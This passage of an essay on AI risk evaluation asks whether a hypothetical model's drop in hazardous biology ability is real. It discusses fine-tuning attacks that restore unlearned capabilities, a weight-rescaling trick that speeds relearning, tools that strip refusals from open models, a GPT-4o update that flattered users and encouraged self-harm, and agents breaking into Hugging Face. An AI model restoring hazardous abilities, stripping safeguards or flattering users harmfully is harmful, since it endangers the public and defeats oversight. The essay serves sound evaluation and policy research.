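A search of the size described for Heron requires 360 fine-tuning runs, not counting repeats with different seeds, but fine-tuning takes little compute compared with pretraining. The long attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 34 processor-hours, so 360 such runs would take about 12,000. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million, according to OpenAI. Even if each run took ten times as many processor-hours on a larger model, the whole search would use about 6% of the gpt-oss-120b total.

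The testers can stop as soon as an attack restores the capability. If training on ten samples of harmless biology restores Heron's score, the developer knows the capability was not removed and can save the rest of the money. The full search is needed only if the early attacks fail. Fine-tuning may not be the most expensive part, since Che and colleagues found that their tampering attacks needed less computation than the leading methods of searching for prompts.

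The objection is much stronger for the comparison model. Building one that matches Heron would mean repeating pretraining without the hazardous biology, which few developers would do to support one claim in a safety report. They can get some of the same evidence from a small pair of models trained on the same two datasets, or from Deeb and Roger's test of held-out facts. A developer who can do neither can still report how much effort it took to restore the ability, but shouldn't say that the ability was removed.

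Building a dangerous model to find out whether one could be built also carries risks, because someone could steal the restored model or copy the training method. To limit these risks, OpenAI kept the fine-tuned weights private and described the training only in outline. Most of its biology tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so the team could measure progress without asking the model to plan an attack. Outside reviewers can often work from transcripts, as METR did, so the developer doesn't have to send them the weights.

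The objection is much weaker for a reported decline, because the developer already has the more dangerous model. Heron's earlier checkpoint scores 64%, and a successful test would produce a second model of roughly the same ability. The developer should guard both equally well and delete the restored one after testing. If fine-tuning raises Heron's score well above 64%, the test has created a more capable model than the developer had before, so the testers should agree beforehand on a score at which they will pause and tighten security.

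The hardest objection to answer is that however long the testers search, someone else could search longer or have a better idea. *A Few Steps Further* observes that the attacker alone controls the fine-tuning budget, so a defence that survives 1,000 steps may fail at 1,100.

A claim that a model resists tampering has to name the budget it was tested against. Heron's developer can show that the score stayed below 35% when two engineers had a month and $100,000 to try to raise it, just as a bridge engineer can show that a bridge holds 40 tonnes without finding the weight that would break it. If the developer repeats the claim in a press release, it has to include the budget there too.

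The testers can also report how the score changed as they spent more, not just the final score. OpenAI did this for repeated attempts at the professional hacking puzzles, fitting a curve to the results and estimating that gpt-oss would need about 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of them. That many tries may be practical for someone searching published software for flaws, but would probably deter an intruder who has to stay unnoticed on a live system. If Heron's score was still climbing when the money ran out, an attacker with slightly more money would probably do better. A score that stayed flat for the last half of the budget would be more reassuring, if it was flat at every learning rate.

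## What does it prove when the ability does not come back?

Suppose Heron's developer runs the whole test. Two engineers spend a month and $100,000, try every attack in the plan, and never get the biology score above 35%. This shows only that they didn't find a way to restore the ability. They would get the same result if the ability were latent and they had missed an attack that works, so the developer can't conclude that the ability is gone.

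### Why failure sets no ceiling

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that testing cannot put an upper bound on what a model can do. Completing a task sets a lower bound on the model's ability, but a failure is ambiguous because testers have no principled way to tell whether they saw the best the model can do. The model might have succeeded with more training, better tools or a new way of interacting with it.

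On a 2024 cybersecurity benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The model's weights had not changed, so the 5% score was far below what it could already do.

A model may also be able to learn a missing skill from the prompt. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models did something similar when they answered questions about hazardous papers after reading the abstracts. Barnett and Thiergart are therefore not very reassured when a model narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task.

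*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) says the lower-bound point is well known and adds that the result also depends on the evaluator, because different evaluators can score the same answers differently. If Heron's testers use long written answers, an evaluator who doesn't recognise a correct laboratory step will wrongly record it as a failure by Heron.

The usual reply is that, to assess misuse, a developer needs to know what a particular attacker could get out of a model, not everything the model could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart largely accept this. They think a test could assess the risk of misuse if the testers were better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities, but they doubt current tests meet that condition. Their objection is stronger for AI systems that act on their own, because these systems might use abilities that no human tester could bring out.

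*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how an argument for safety could depend on the attacker's skill. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The claim in this template is that a model can't give unacceptable help with cyberattacks even without safeguards. Limited testing may be enough if the attacker is unskilled. If the attacker is sophisticated, the testers should keep improving their prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little gain.

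At least one developer has adopted a similar rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy that ties the resources for testing to those of the relevant attackers. The review scores the policy at 75% on this point and recommends more detail about those resources, including the computing power for fine-tuning. Without that detail, an outsider can't tell which attacker the bound applies to.

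Researchers disagree about how hard the testers should try. Shah and colleagues aim to match the effort of a motivated attacker and consider exceeding it "likely too conservative". Barnett and Thiergart think the testers have to do better than the attackers. That is feasible while the weights are secret, because the testers can fine-tune the model and outsiders can't, but the testers lose this advantage if someone steals the weights.

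Goemans and colleagues suggest allowing for unknown methods by setting the danger threshold conservatively. If Heron would become dangerous at a score of about 60%, its developer might treat anything above 35% as a failure. That 25-point margin would cover gradual improvements in the attackers' methods. It would not have covered Naptime, or the ten harmless samples that raised the RMU model's biology score by about 32 points.

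### How much a clean result should change the odds

When a test fails to bring out an ability, the strength of the evidence that the model lacks it depends on how often the test would have found the ability if it had been there. Barnett and Thiergart are therefore too sweeping when they write that such a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that before the test there is an 80% chance that Heron's ability is latent and a 20% chance that it is gone, and that the test never seems to restore an ability that was gone. In 1,000 such cases, the ability would be latent in 800 and gone in 200. A test that finds latent abilities 90% of the time would miss 80 of the 800. Adding the 200 cases where the ability is gone gives 280 clean results, and the ability would still be latent in 80 of them, or 29%. A test that finds only half would miss 400, so the ability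 would still be latent in 67% of its 600 clean results.

With *p* for the chance before the test and *d* for the detection rate, the general formula is:

chance that the ability is still latent = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Chance before the test | After a clean result, if the test finds 50% | If it finds 90% | If it finds 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 29% | 4% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
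| 20% | 11% | 2% | 0.2% |

The starting chance could come from earlier recovery experiments. In the benchmark by Che and colleagues, tampering restored most of the lost biology score for seven of the eight unlearning methods, and the eighth had badly damaged the model. So 80% may be too low for deliberate unlearning. Accidental declines like Heron's have no similar record, and for them 80% is a guess. The developer could avoid arguing about the number by publishing the detection rate and letting readers choose their own starting chance.

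Measuring the detection rate requires models known to have the ability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their methods bring the ability out. She argues that without that figure, nobody can judge how much a clean result proves.

Testers could estimate the detection rate by trying to unlock password-locked copies of Heron's earlier checkpoint, but ten copies wouldn't be enough. If they unlocked nine, the best estimate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 61%. At that rate, the chance of a latent ability after a clean result would also be about 61%.

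The estimate may also be too optimistic. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models to be good at the hidden task, so the ability may have been easier to bring out than one a model learned incidentally. They also intended these models only for testing whether a method finds abilities that some prompt could bring out, and perhaps no prompt would bring out Heron's biology ability.

False alarms weaken a clean result as well. Fine-tuning on hazardous papers can teach the ability to a model that never had it, so the test might "restore" something that was gone. Kaur's formula allows for this with a false-alarm rate, *f*:

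odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − f)

An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, a clean result lowers the odds to 0.8 to 1, or a 44% chance instead of 29%. If the two rates are equal, a clean result is no evidence either way. If an attack gives the ability to nearly every model, its results can't show whether the ability was latent or missing. If such an attack failed on Heron, the engineers should first suspect a fault in the run.

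Repeating the test helps only if the second team can find abilities that the first would miss. If the second team also had a 90% detection rate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first team's, a second clean result would lower the chance that the ability is still there from 29% to about 4%. But if the 10% of latent abilities that the first team would miss are ones that no known method can reach, the second team would miss them too, and the chance would stay at 29% however many teams tried. Barnett and Thiergart's argument is strongest here, because locked models can only be used to measure how well testers find abilities that somebody knew how to hide.

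### A hundred failed attempts

A developer can also count attempts. Suppose the engineers make 100 independent fine-tuning runs, with settings drawn at random from a stated range, and none restores the ability. If each run had a 3% chance of restoring it, all 100 would fail about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3%.

Medical researchers use the same calculation when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls it the "rule of three": after *n* patients without a case, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. The paper warns against concluding that the drug doesn't cause the side effect, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. The 95% level is only a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*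 describes a formula for other levels. At 99% confidence, 100 failures give a bound of about 4.5%.

The 3% bound applies to a single run. An attacker who made 100 runs, each with a 3% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. To be 95% confident that an attacker making 100 runs had no more than a 5% chance overall, the engineers would need about 5,800 failed runs, 58 times as many as the attacker makes. For cheap, automated attacks, this favours Barnett and Thiergart's view that matching the attacker's effort isn't enough.

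The runs also have to be independent. Kaur stresses that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each guided by the last, has completed only one trial. Even separate runs resemble one another if they share data and software. If 100 runs fall into four groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, a standard correction counts them as about 29 independent runs, which raises the bound to roughly 10%.

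Guided attempts can still be the better use of money. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a skilled campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Suppose also that a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. One failed campaign is then as much evidence that a model is acceptable as harmless answers to about 4,400 fixed prompts.

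The rule of three also shows how much evidence a high-stakes decision would need. Suppose that wrongly treating a latent ability as gone is 100 times as bad as delaying a release needlessly. By Kaur's decision rule, the developer should go ahead only if the odds that the ability is latent are at most 1 to 100. If the odds start at 4 to 1, a clean result would have to cut them by a factor of 400, so the test could miss no more than one latent ability in 400. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, the engineers would have to unlock about 1,200 locked models without a failure. That is hardly practical, so a developer who starts from an 80% chance that the ability is latent would also need other evidence, such as a comparison with a matched model that never learned the biology.

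All these bounds apply only to the kind of attempt the engineers made. *Missing data as data* makes a related point about burglaries. If 99% of a city's people report none, burglary is probably rare there, but silence from most of the city would leave much more doubt. Heron's engineers can't come close to trying every possible attack, because nobody has a list of them all.

The general reason, according to Kaur, is that a harm might occur only under conditions that are common in real use but that the test almost never samples. The test would then find no harm, even though the harm was nearly certain in practice. The difference in conditions can be small. The unlearning method TAR resisted fine-tuning at one learning rate and failed at a higher one. A hundred runs at the lower rate might well all have failed to restore the ability, giving an upper bound of 3% on the chance that such a run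 succeeds. That bound would have been correct for those runs but would not have applied to runs at the higher rate.

### Can the weights themselves provide a guarantee?

If testers can never try every attack, a developer might prefer to prove something about the model itself. One candidate is mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent. Deeb and Roger's strict standard of removal requires zero mutual information between the weights and the removed fact. Rosati and colleagues proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance* that even a model with no information left about the fact need not take long to recover it.

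Recovery time is the number of updates an attack needs to bring the loss down to a chosen threshold. It has a definite value only for an attack with a specified set of trainable weights, training algorithm, step size and method of sampling examples. If the loss never gets that low, the recovery time is infinite. Testing can't guarantee a minimum recovery time for a whole family of attacks, because if the fastest attack tested took 2,000 updates, an untested one might take fewer.

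Their counterexample is a model with one weight, *a*. The input X is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the correct answer is X itself. The model's output is aX. If the developer releases the model with a = 0, the output is zero for both inputs and carries no information about the correct answer. The loss is:

½(aX − X)² = ½(a − 1)²

The two sides are equal because X² is always 1. At a = 0, the slope of the loss is −1, so one update with a step size of 1 moves the weight to 1. The loss is now zero and every answer is correct.

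A guarantee based only on mutual information would have to set the same minimum recovery time for every model with zero information. This model has zero information and recovers in one update, so the guaranteed minimum can't be higher than that. Filtering has the same problem. Rosati and colleagues add a separate set of weights for useful work and train only those, on safe data. The weight *a* stays at zero and has never been trained on the harmful data, but one update still restores the ability.

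The example is extreme, since the input contains the answer and the attacker uses the ideal step size, and it doesn't show that real models recover in one step. But a language model that keeps its ordinary biology knowledge may also have much of what a hazardous task needs, even if its outputs reveal nothing about that task.

Now suppose the model has two weights, a and b, and outputs abX. The developer can release it with a = 0 and b = 1, or with both weights at zero. Both versions always output zero, so mutual information is zero for both, but their recovery times differ. The first version gives perfect answers again after one update with a step size of 1. The second never recovers through gradient descent, because the slope is zero for both weights.

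Rosati and colleagues also built a version with a real language model of 160 million weights. They froze the model and attached a small component for sorting news stories by topic, set to output zero for every story. They varied a scale factor, *s*, inside the component. When *s* was 1, the first training update typically brought accuracy to 70% or more. When *s* was 0.02, reaching 70% took a median of 306 updates, and when it was 0.015, none of the five runs reached 70% within 500. A tester who saw only those five runs would have reported that the ability did not come back. But dividing the learning rate by *s*², which multiplies it by about 4,400 when *s* is 0.015, makes the training equivalent to training with *s* at 1.

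### The news-sorting experiment

They tested what unlearning does in practice on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, using a news-sorting task. To remove the model's ability to tell world news from business news, they trained its internal activity on those stories to resemble its activity on randomly chosen sports and science stories. Accuracy on world and business news fell from 91.7% to 53.4%, close to guessing, while accuracy on sports and science was 96.3%.

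They also trained simple decoders to read the removed topics from the model's internal activity. In the last layer, the decoder found slightly less information than in a network with random weights. But the unlearned model regained the ability within a few hundred updates, while the random network still hadn't learned it after 1,000.

Rescaling the unlearned model's query and key weights by a factor of 32 left every output the same but cut the number of updates needed to restore the ability from 280 to 25. Both runs used the same training examples and the same choice of learning rates. An engineer who stopped after 200 updates would have failed to restore the ability without the rescaling and succeeded with it, although ordinary tests would give the same results for both models.

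Rosati and colleagues acknowledge several limits of this experiment. The drop from 280 to 25 comes from one seed. The decoders measure only information that a simple formula can read, so the experiment doesn't establish that unlearning removed everything. It also doesn't identify every reason the unlearned model recovered slowly. A pretrained copy never adapted to the task learned it in 75 updates, but that doesn't show how much of the knowledge that survived unlearning was general and how much was specific to the task.

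They conclude that a guarantee has to constrain how the model changes under attack, which measuring information at release does not do. They do not conclude that unlearning and filtering are useless, since either may slow an attack. Defences against tampering have generally held up poorly against attackers who adapt to them.

### What the developer may say, and for how long

Heron's developer could truthfully report that the engineers never raised the score above 35%, if it also gives their budget, the kinds of attack they used and the number of locked copies that the same methods unlocked. It shouldn't say that the ability is gone, or present a 3% bound on one kind of run as a 3% chance that Heron is dangerous.

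*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends publishing a capability result as a lower bound, along with the test conditions, so that others know what the developer did and didn't try. For Heron, that would mean reporting that the model can score *at least* 35%, which is less flattering than "no more than 35%" but matches what the engineers found.

Such a statement also goes out of date. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes benchmark results as snapshots in time. It also argues that a claim about a model's abilities is a claim about one testing set-up unless it explains how the testers tried to bring those abilities out. Heron's result would apply only to the weights that the engineers attacked, so the developer would have to repeat the test after any further training.

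New methods can overturn the result even if the weights stay the same. Shah and colleagues worry that someone outside the company could discover a technique that works through ordinary access to the model, suddenly giving users of a model already in service abilities that never went through safety testing. Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer monitor public leaderboards and code repositories for such techniques and commit in advance to a procedure for revising the safety case. They concede that some people will keep their improvements secret, that harm could spread before anyone notices, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

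An attack budget stated in dollars also becomes outdated. If $100,000 buys twice as much computing power in two years, an attacker who spends that amount then will have twice as much as Heron's engineers had. The developer should therefore give the budget in processor-hours as well as dollars.

There is no standard period for which a clean result stays valid, so any expiry date is a judgement. A sensible policy would still set one, and would require an earlier retest if the weights change or someone publishes a method that restores a similar ability in another model. As long as Heron runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can retest it and withdraw it if the new method restores the ability.

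## Why do open weights raise the stakes?

If Heron's developer publishes the weights, it can no longer withdraw the model, because it can't recall copies that others have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published four months later. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model from the hosting site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

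OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but only people who wanted the correction would install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls publication one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back afterwards. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM open models.

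Developers can't recall weights once they release them, which is especially a problem when an ability is latent. If Heron scored 64% on the biology test, its developer would at least know what it was publishing. If Heron scores 27% but the ability is still in the weights, the developer may find out only when someone else restores it.

### What a download changes

A company that runs its own model can use other safeguards. It can filter out dangerous requests and answers, check who its customers are, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. A customer who found a prompt that revived Heron's biology ability would still have to get past these safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that anyone who has the weights can easily switch off the filters, and that central monitoring is impossible. If the ability comes back in a downloaded copy, no other safeguard will prevent its use.

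Most people who download a model don't know how to restore a missing ability, but a skilled group could restore it and publish the altered model for everyone else. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups of users, from people who only run existing software to organisations with resources like a developer's. The attack budget in Heron's tampering claim should therefore match the most capable group that might share its work, not the typical user. Fewer people could use an altered version of a very large model, because even running it takes expensive hardware.

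Someone could also restore the ability by accident. Zephyr-7B regained most of its lost biology score after training on ten harmless samples, so a hospital that fine-tuned Heron on ordinary medical text might restore the hazardous knowledge without noticing.

Open weights also increase the number of attempts. Suppose people download Heron 3 million times in its first month, one download in 10,000 leads to an attempt to restore the biology capability, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. That makes 300 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The attempt rate and the success rate are invented, and real attempts would resemble one another, which makes at least one success less likely. But the developer could not measure either rate, because it would not see the attempts or their results.

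Attackers can also use methods that nobody knew about on the day of release. The rescaling trick that Rosati, Carbo and colleagues described in October 2026 sped up relearning in a filtered model from 2025. Casper and colleagues mention two broader methods, fine-tuning on a few examples and letting a model reason for longer, that have both raised models well above their advertised abilities. The developer can still retest Heron after such a discovery, but once the weights are public, it can do little about a bad result except warn people.

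### When the stronger checkpoint is public too

Some developers publish checkpoints from the whole course of training. EleutherAI, which led the *Deep Ignorance* project, did this with Pythia, a family of small language models that it released for research in 2023. Each model comes with 154 checkpoints, from the untrained network to the final version at step 143,000, including one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 onwards. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion weights and is weak by current standards, so releasing these checkpoints poses little danger.

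If Heron's developer published its checkpoints in the same way, including the one that scored 64% and the later one that scored 27%, anyone who wanted help with biology would download the earlier one. They wouldn't have to fine-tune anything, and it wouldn't matter to them whether the later model's ability was latent or gone. The decline wouldn't protect anyone, even if all four claims were true of the later Heron.

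The earlier checkpoint would lack whatever Heron had since learned about programming, but an attacker might be able to get both abilities in one model by training the later model to imitate the earlier one's internal activity. Xiao and colleagues tried this on their own unlearning method and recovered little, but it might work better against a weaker method.

A developer should therefore judge a release by the most capable checkpoint that people can download, even if it published that checkpoint earlier under another name. It can rely on the lower score only if it has kept the stronger checkpoint private. Removing a published checkpoint from a website doesn't help because, as with a withdrawn open model, people may already have copies.

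Withholding checkpoints hinders outside researchers, who use them to study how abilities appear and fade. But the developer could withhold only the checkpoints from the period when the score for the hazardous capability was high, and publish the rest.

### Four kinds of access

A claim that prompting no longer elicits the capability may be enough for a model that outsiders can only chat with. But outsiders can gain more access through customer fine-tuning or theft, even if the developer never publishes the weights.

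| Situation | What an outsider can change | What the developer can still do | Claim it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights, chat access | Prompts and tools | Filter, monitor, retest and withdraw | Prompting claim |
| Closed weights, customer fine-tuning | Prompts, tools and, through the developer's service, the weights | All of that, and inspect the training data and each new model | Tampering claim, for the training that the service allows |
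| Stolen weights | Everything | Retest, but not control the stolen copy | Tampering claim, for the thief's budget |
| Open weights | Everything | Retest, but not control any copy | Tampering claim, for the largest budget that anyone is likely to bring, now or later |

The score claim is not enough in any of these situations, because even a chat customer can try a better prompt.

Some companies offer an intermediate option, letting customers fine-tune a closed model on their own data without giving them the weights. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which cost $17.42 for one dataset and $37.95 for another. Unlike the open models in the same study, GPT-4o-mini gave fewer harmful answers after fine-tuning. OpenAI's fine-tuning log recorded a safety evaluation, so the company had apparently added its own checks, though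 outsiders couldn't see what they were.

Such checks concern harmful behaviour in general, and a latent ability could get past some of them. Casper and colleagues cite research on customers who disguise harmful training data, but a customer who wanted to revive Heron's biology might not need any harmful data. Ten samples of ordinary biology would pass inspection. The company would have to test each fine-tuned model for the missing ability and keep its filters running in case the test failed to detect it.

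Stolen weights give the thief as much technical freedom as published ones. Fewer people have them, at least at first, and a government that stole a model might well keep it to itself. But a government could be much better funded than a typical downloader. It might also steal the earlier checkpoint if the developer stores it in the same place, and then the later model's decline in capability would offer no protection. A developer that has established only the prompting claim is relying on its computer security for everything else.

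For open weights, a claim that the ability was removed is useful in addition to a claim that the model resists tampering. One clever method could suddenly make a latent ability easy to recover, whereas an attacker who wants to restore a removed ability still has to find material that teaches it, whatever new methods appear. But the removal claim doesn't establish a minimum effort for restoring the ability, so it can't replace testing the model against a given amount of attacker effort.

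### What people already do to open models

In May 2026, the Financial Times reported on software that removes refusals from open models (the article also ran in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). The maker of one such tool told the newspaper that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. An NPR report from the same month, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, found over 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose refusals had been removed with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024.

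The two counts probably overlap, so they can't be added. The first comes from someone with an interest in his tool's popularity, and one person can account for many downloads. The tenfold growth in NPR's figures is more informative.

All of these models now answer questions they used to refuse, but none has regained a lost ability. In the newspaper's test, Meta's Llama 3.3 answered a question about a lethal poison that it had previously refused. Removing the refusal didn't add to its knowledge of toxicology. If Heron's score fell because it had started refusing, removing the refusals would reverse the decline. If the knowledge is latent, Heron would still give wrong answers after that change until someone trained it further.

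Neither article counts models with restored abilities, so we can't tell from the figures how often people try to restore them. The figures do show how fast an easy modification spreads. The tool's maker said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If somebody found an equally easy way to restore unlearned biology knowledge, people would probably share the results just as quickly.

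Casper and colleagues describe how people have fine-tuned open models specifically to do harm. Altered image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material, and researchers have found language models tuned for malicious tasks. How people use altered language models is harder to establish because they run on private computers. NPR found scattered examples, such as a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with one. It also described legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

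### How far open models trail closed ones

The size of the gap between open and closed models matters because a weak model can't give an attacker much help, however thoroughly someone modifies it. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the latest estimate, from October 2026. On Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities, the best open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability at four months.

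In July, the UK AI Security Institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in its earlier internal tests. The institute used different tests from Epoch AI's and an older model, GLM-5.2, so comparing the two estimates doesn't show whether the gap has since widened. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber work when it was released, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

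A lag of a few months can matter a lot. The UK institute reported that two closed models from April 2026 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen. If open models stay six or seven months behind, they will reach that level in October or November. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the institute's warning that a shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. These estimates don't cover biology, so they can't show how a restored Heron would compare with closed models in that field.

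### The case for publishing weights

On 24 July 2026, twenty-five organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Reflection AI, published an open letter urging US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models (Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). The number of signatories reached 77 within days, according to the news site PPC Land, and more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft's later copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI had joined by then. Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

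Both sides have money at stake. Shepard (2026), writing in Fortune, points out that wider use of open models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips, while Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open ones. These interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments carefully, but not to dismiss them.

The letter concedes that developers can't control weights once they are published, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that openness is worth the risk because small companies, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one or depending on a single supplier. Tse and colleagues add that a hospital can keep sensitive data on its own computers, and that people can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. The letter also warns that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see,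 and that depending on a few of them creates single points of failure.

Open weights have helped research in this field. Łucki, Deeb and Che, with their colleagues, all used open models to show that unlearned abilities come back. If every developer had kept its weights private, outsiders would have had to take claims of removal largely on trust, or review them under a nondisclosure agreement, as METR did for OpenAI. But these studies used fairly small models, so they don't show that researchers need unrestricted access to the most capable ones. A developer could give vetted researchers access to the weights of those models without publishing them.

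The argument about defence is more disputed. According to the letter, defenders need models comparable to those of attackers with advanced AI so they can find and fix weaknesses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

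A result Epoch AI published in October supports the critic. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Firefox's makers could ship fixes sooner, so the attackers' advantage may not last. But the weights were already public when the result appeared, even though Z.AI had released the model in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives testers more time, but it can't take account of tests done after the weights are public.

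The defence argument is harder to make for biology. In a post published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees with much of the letter and denies ever seeking a ban on open models, but rejects the assumption that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle such questions. That seems the right standard, though no test before release can fully establish whether attackers or defenders would benefit more over the following years.

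The argument that open weights help defenders is even weaker when a developer reports a decline. If Heron's developer says the biology ability is gone, it can't also count that ability as a benefit to defenders. Defenders would download a model that scores 27%, while an attacker might do the extra work to restore the ability. Most of the other benefits of open weights, such as cheaper software and local control of data, don't depend on hazardous biology. So the general case for open models is no reason to publish Heron before testing whether its decline is real.

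### Should only added risk count?

Defenders of open models often argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds very little risk if all its abilities are already easy to get elsewhere.

This argument is strong in Heron's case. Four recent open models score between 78% and 86% on WMDP biology. Even if someone restored Heron to 64%, an attacker would still do better with one of those models, at least as far as that test can measure. OpenAI and Reflection AI reasoned similarly about their own releases.

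The argument works less well for the most capable open model, because attackers have no equally capable open model to use instead. A developer might point to a closed model with the same abilities, but an attacker using that model faces filters and may lose their account. The open model can therefore be more useful for causing harm even if the two models have equal scores.

Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can also add up. Suppose the best open model scores 40% on a test of practical help with weapons, and every developer may publish a model that beats the current best by up to three points. Each release looks harmless compared with the last, but the seventh could score 61%. If serious danger begins at 60%, the rule would still allow that release. Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the cumulative trend periodically, and a fixed danger threshold would also help catch this buildup.

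The developer of the seventh model might reply that a competitor will publish an equivalent model next month anyway. If so, holding back alone would achieve little beyond a month's delay. But if every developer reasons this way, each can use the others' releases to excuse its own. The reply is much more convincing when an equivalent model is already public than when the developer is only predicting one.

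The amount of risk open models have added so far is uncertain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear how much they will add compared with closed models. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss can't settle this because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, and a fair comparison would put the same effort into every model.

For a model whose score has fallen, that means comparing the restored version with its rivals. If Heron at 64% or above would add nothing to what other open models can do, its developer can argue for release on that ground without claiming that training removed anything. If a restored Heron would add something, the developer needs training to have actually removed the capability, and comparing the 27% score with other models would hide the risk from the restored version.

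## Who should have to prove that the ability is gone?

If Heron's developer says the biology ability is gone and a critic says it is still in the weights, neither may be able to settle the matter. The developer has run only ordinary tests, and the critic doesn't have the weights. Someone still has to decide which safeguards Heron needs and whether to publish it. A burden of proof guides those decisions in the meantime by setting what everyone assumes and how strong the evidence must be to overturn that assumption.

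Under American law, the maker of a new drug has to show the regulator that it is safe before selling it, but the maker of a dietary supplement can generally sell it until the regulator shows that it is unsafe. The required strength of evidence varies too. Someone suing for damages usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

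One possible rule, "safe unless the ability is shown", lets the developer treat Heron as harmless because its biology score is 27%, until somebody demonstrates otherwise. The opposite rule is "present unless recovery has been seriously tried", which requires the developer to treat Heron as a model that scores 64% until competent testers have tried to restore the ability and failed.

Under the more lenient rule, a developer benefits from testing badly, even if no one is dishonest. A weak test that finds nothing leaves the favourable assumption in place and costs less than a strong one. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks on which the model does poorly, possibly because of commercial pressure to release it. Under the stricter rule, a weak test doesn't help the developer. That rule also makes the developer responsible for the proof, which is sensible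 because only the developer has the earlier checkpoint, the training records and, for a closed model, the weights.

Both rules lead to mistakes. Suppose that 100 models have declined as Heron did, that nobody has tested them further, and that relaxing safeguards on a model with a latent ability does 100 times as much harm as keeping needless safeguards on a model that has lost it. If the ability is latent in 80 of the models, assuming that it is gone does 8,000 units of harm and assuming that it is present does 20. If it is latent in only five, the figures are 500 and 95. Assuming that the ability is gone does less harm only when fewer than about one model in 100 still has it.

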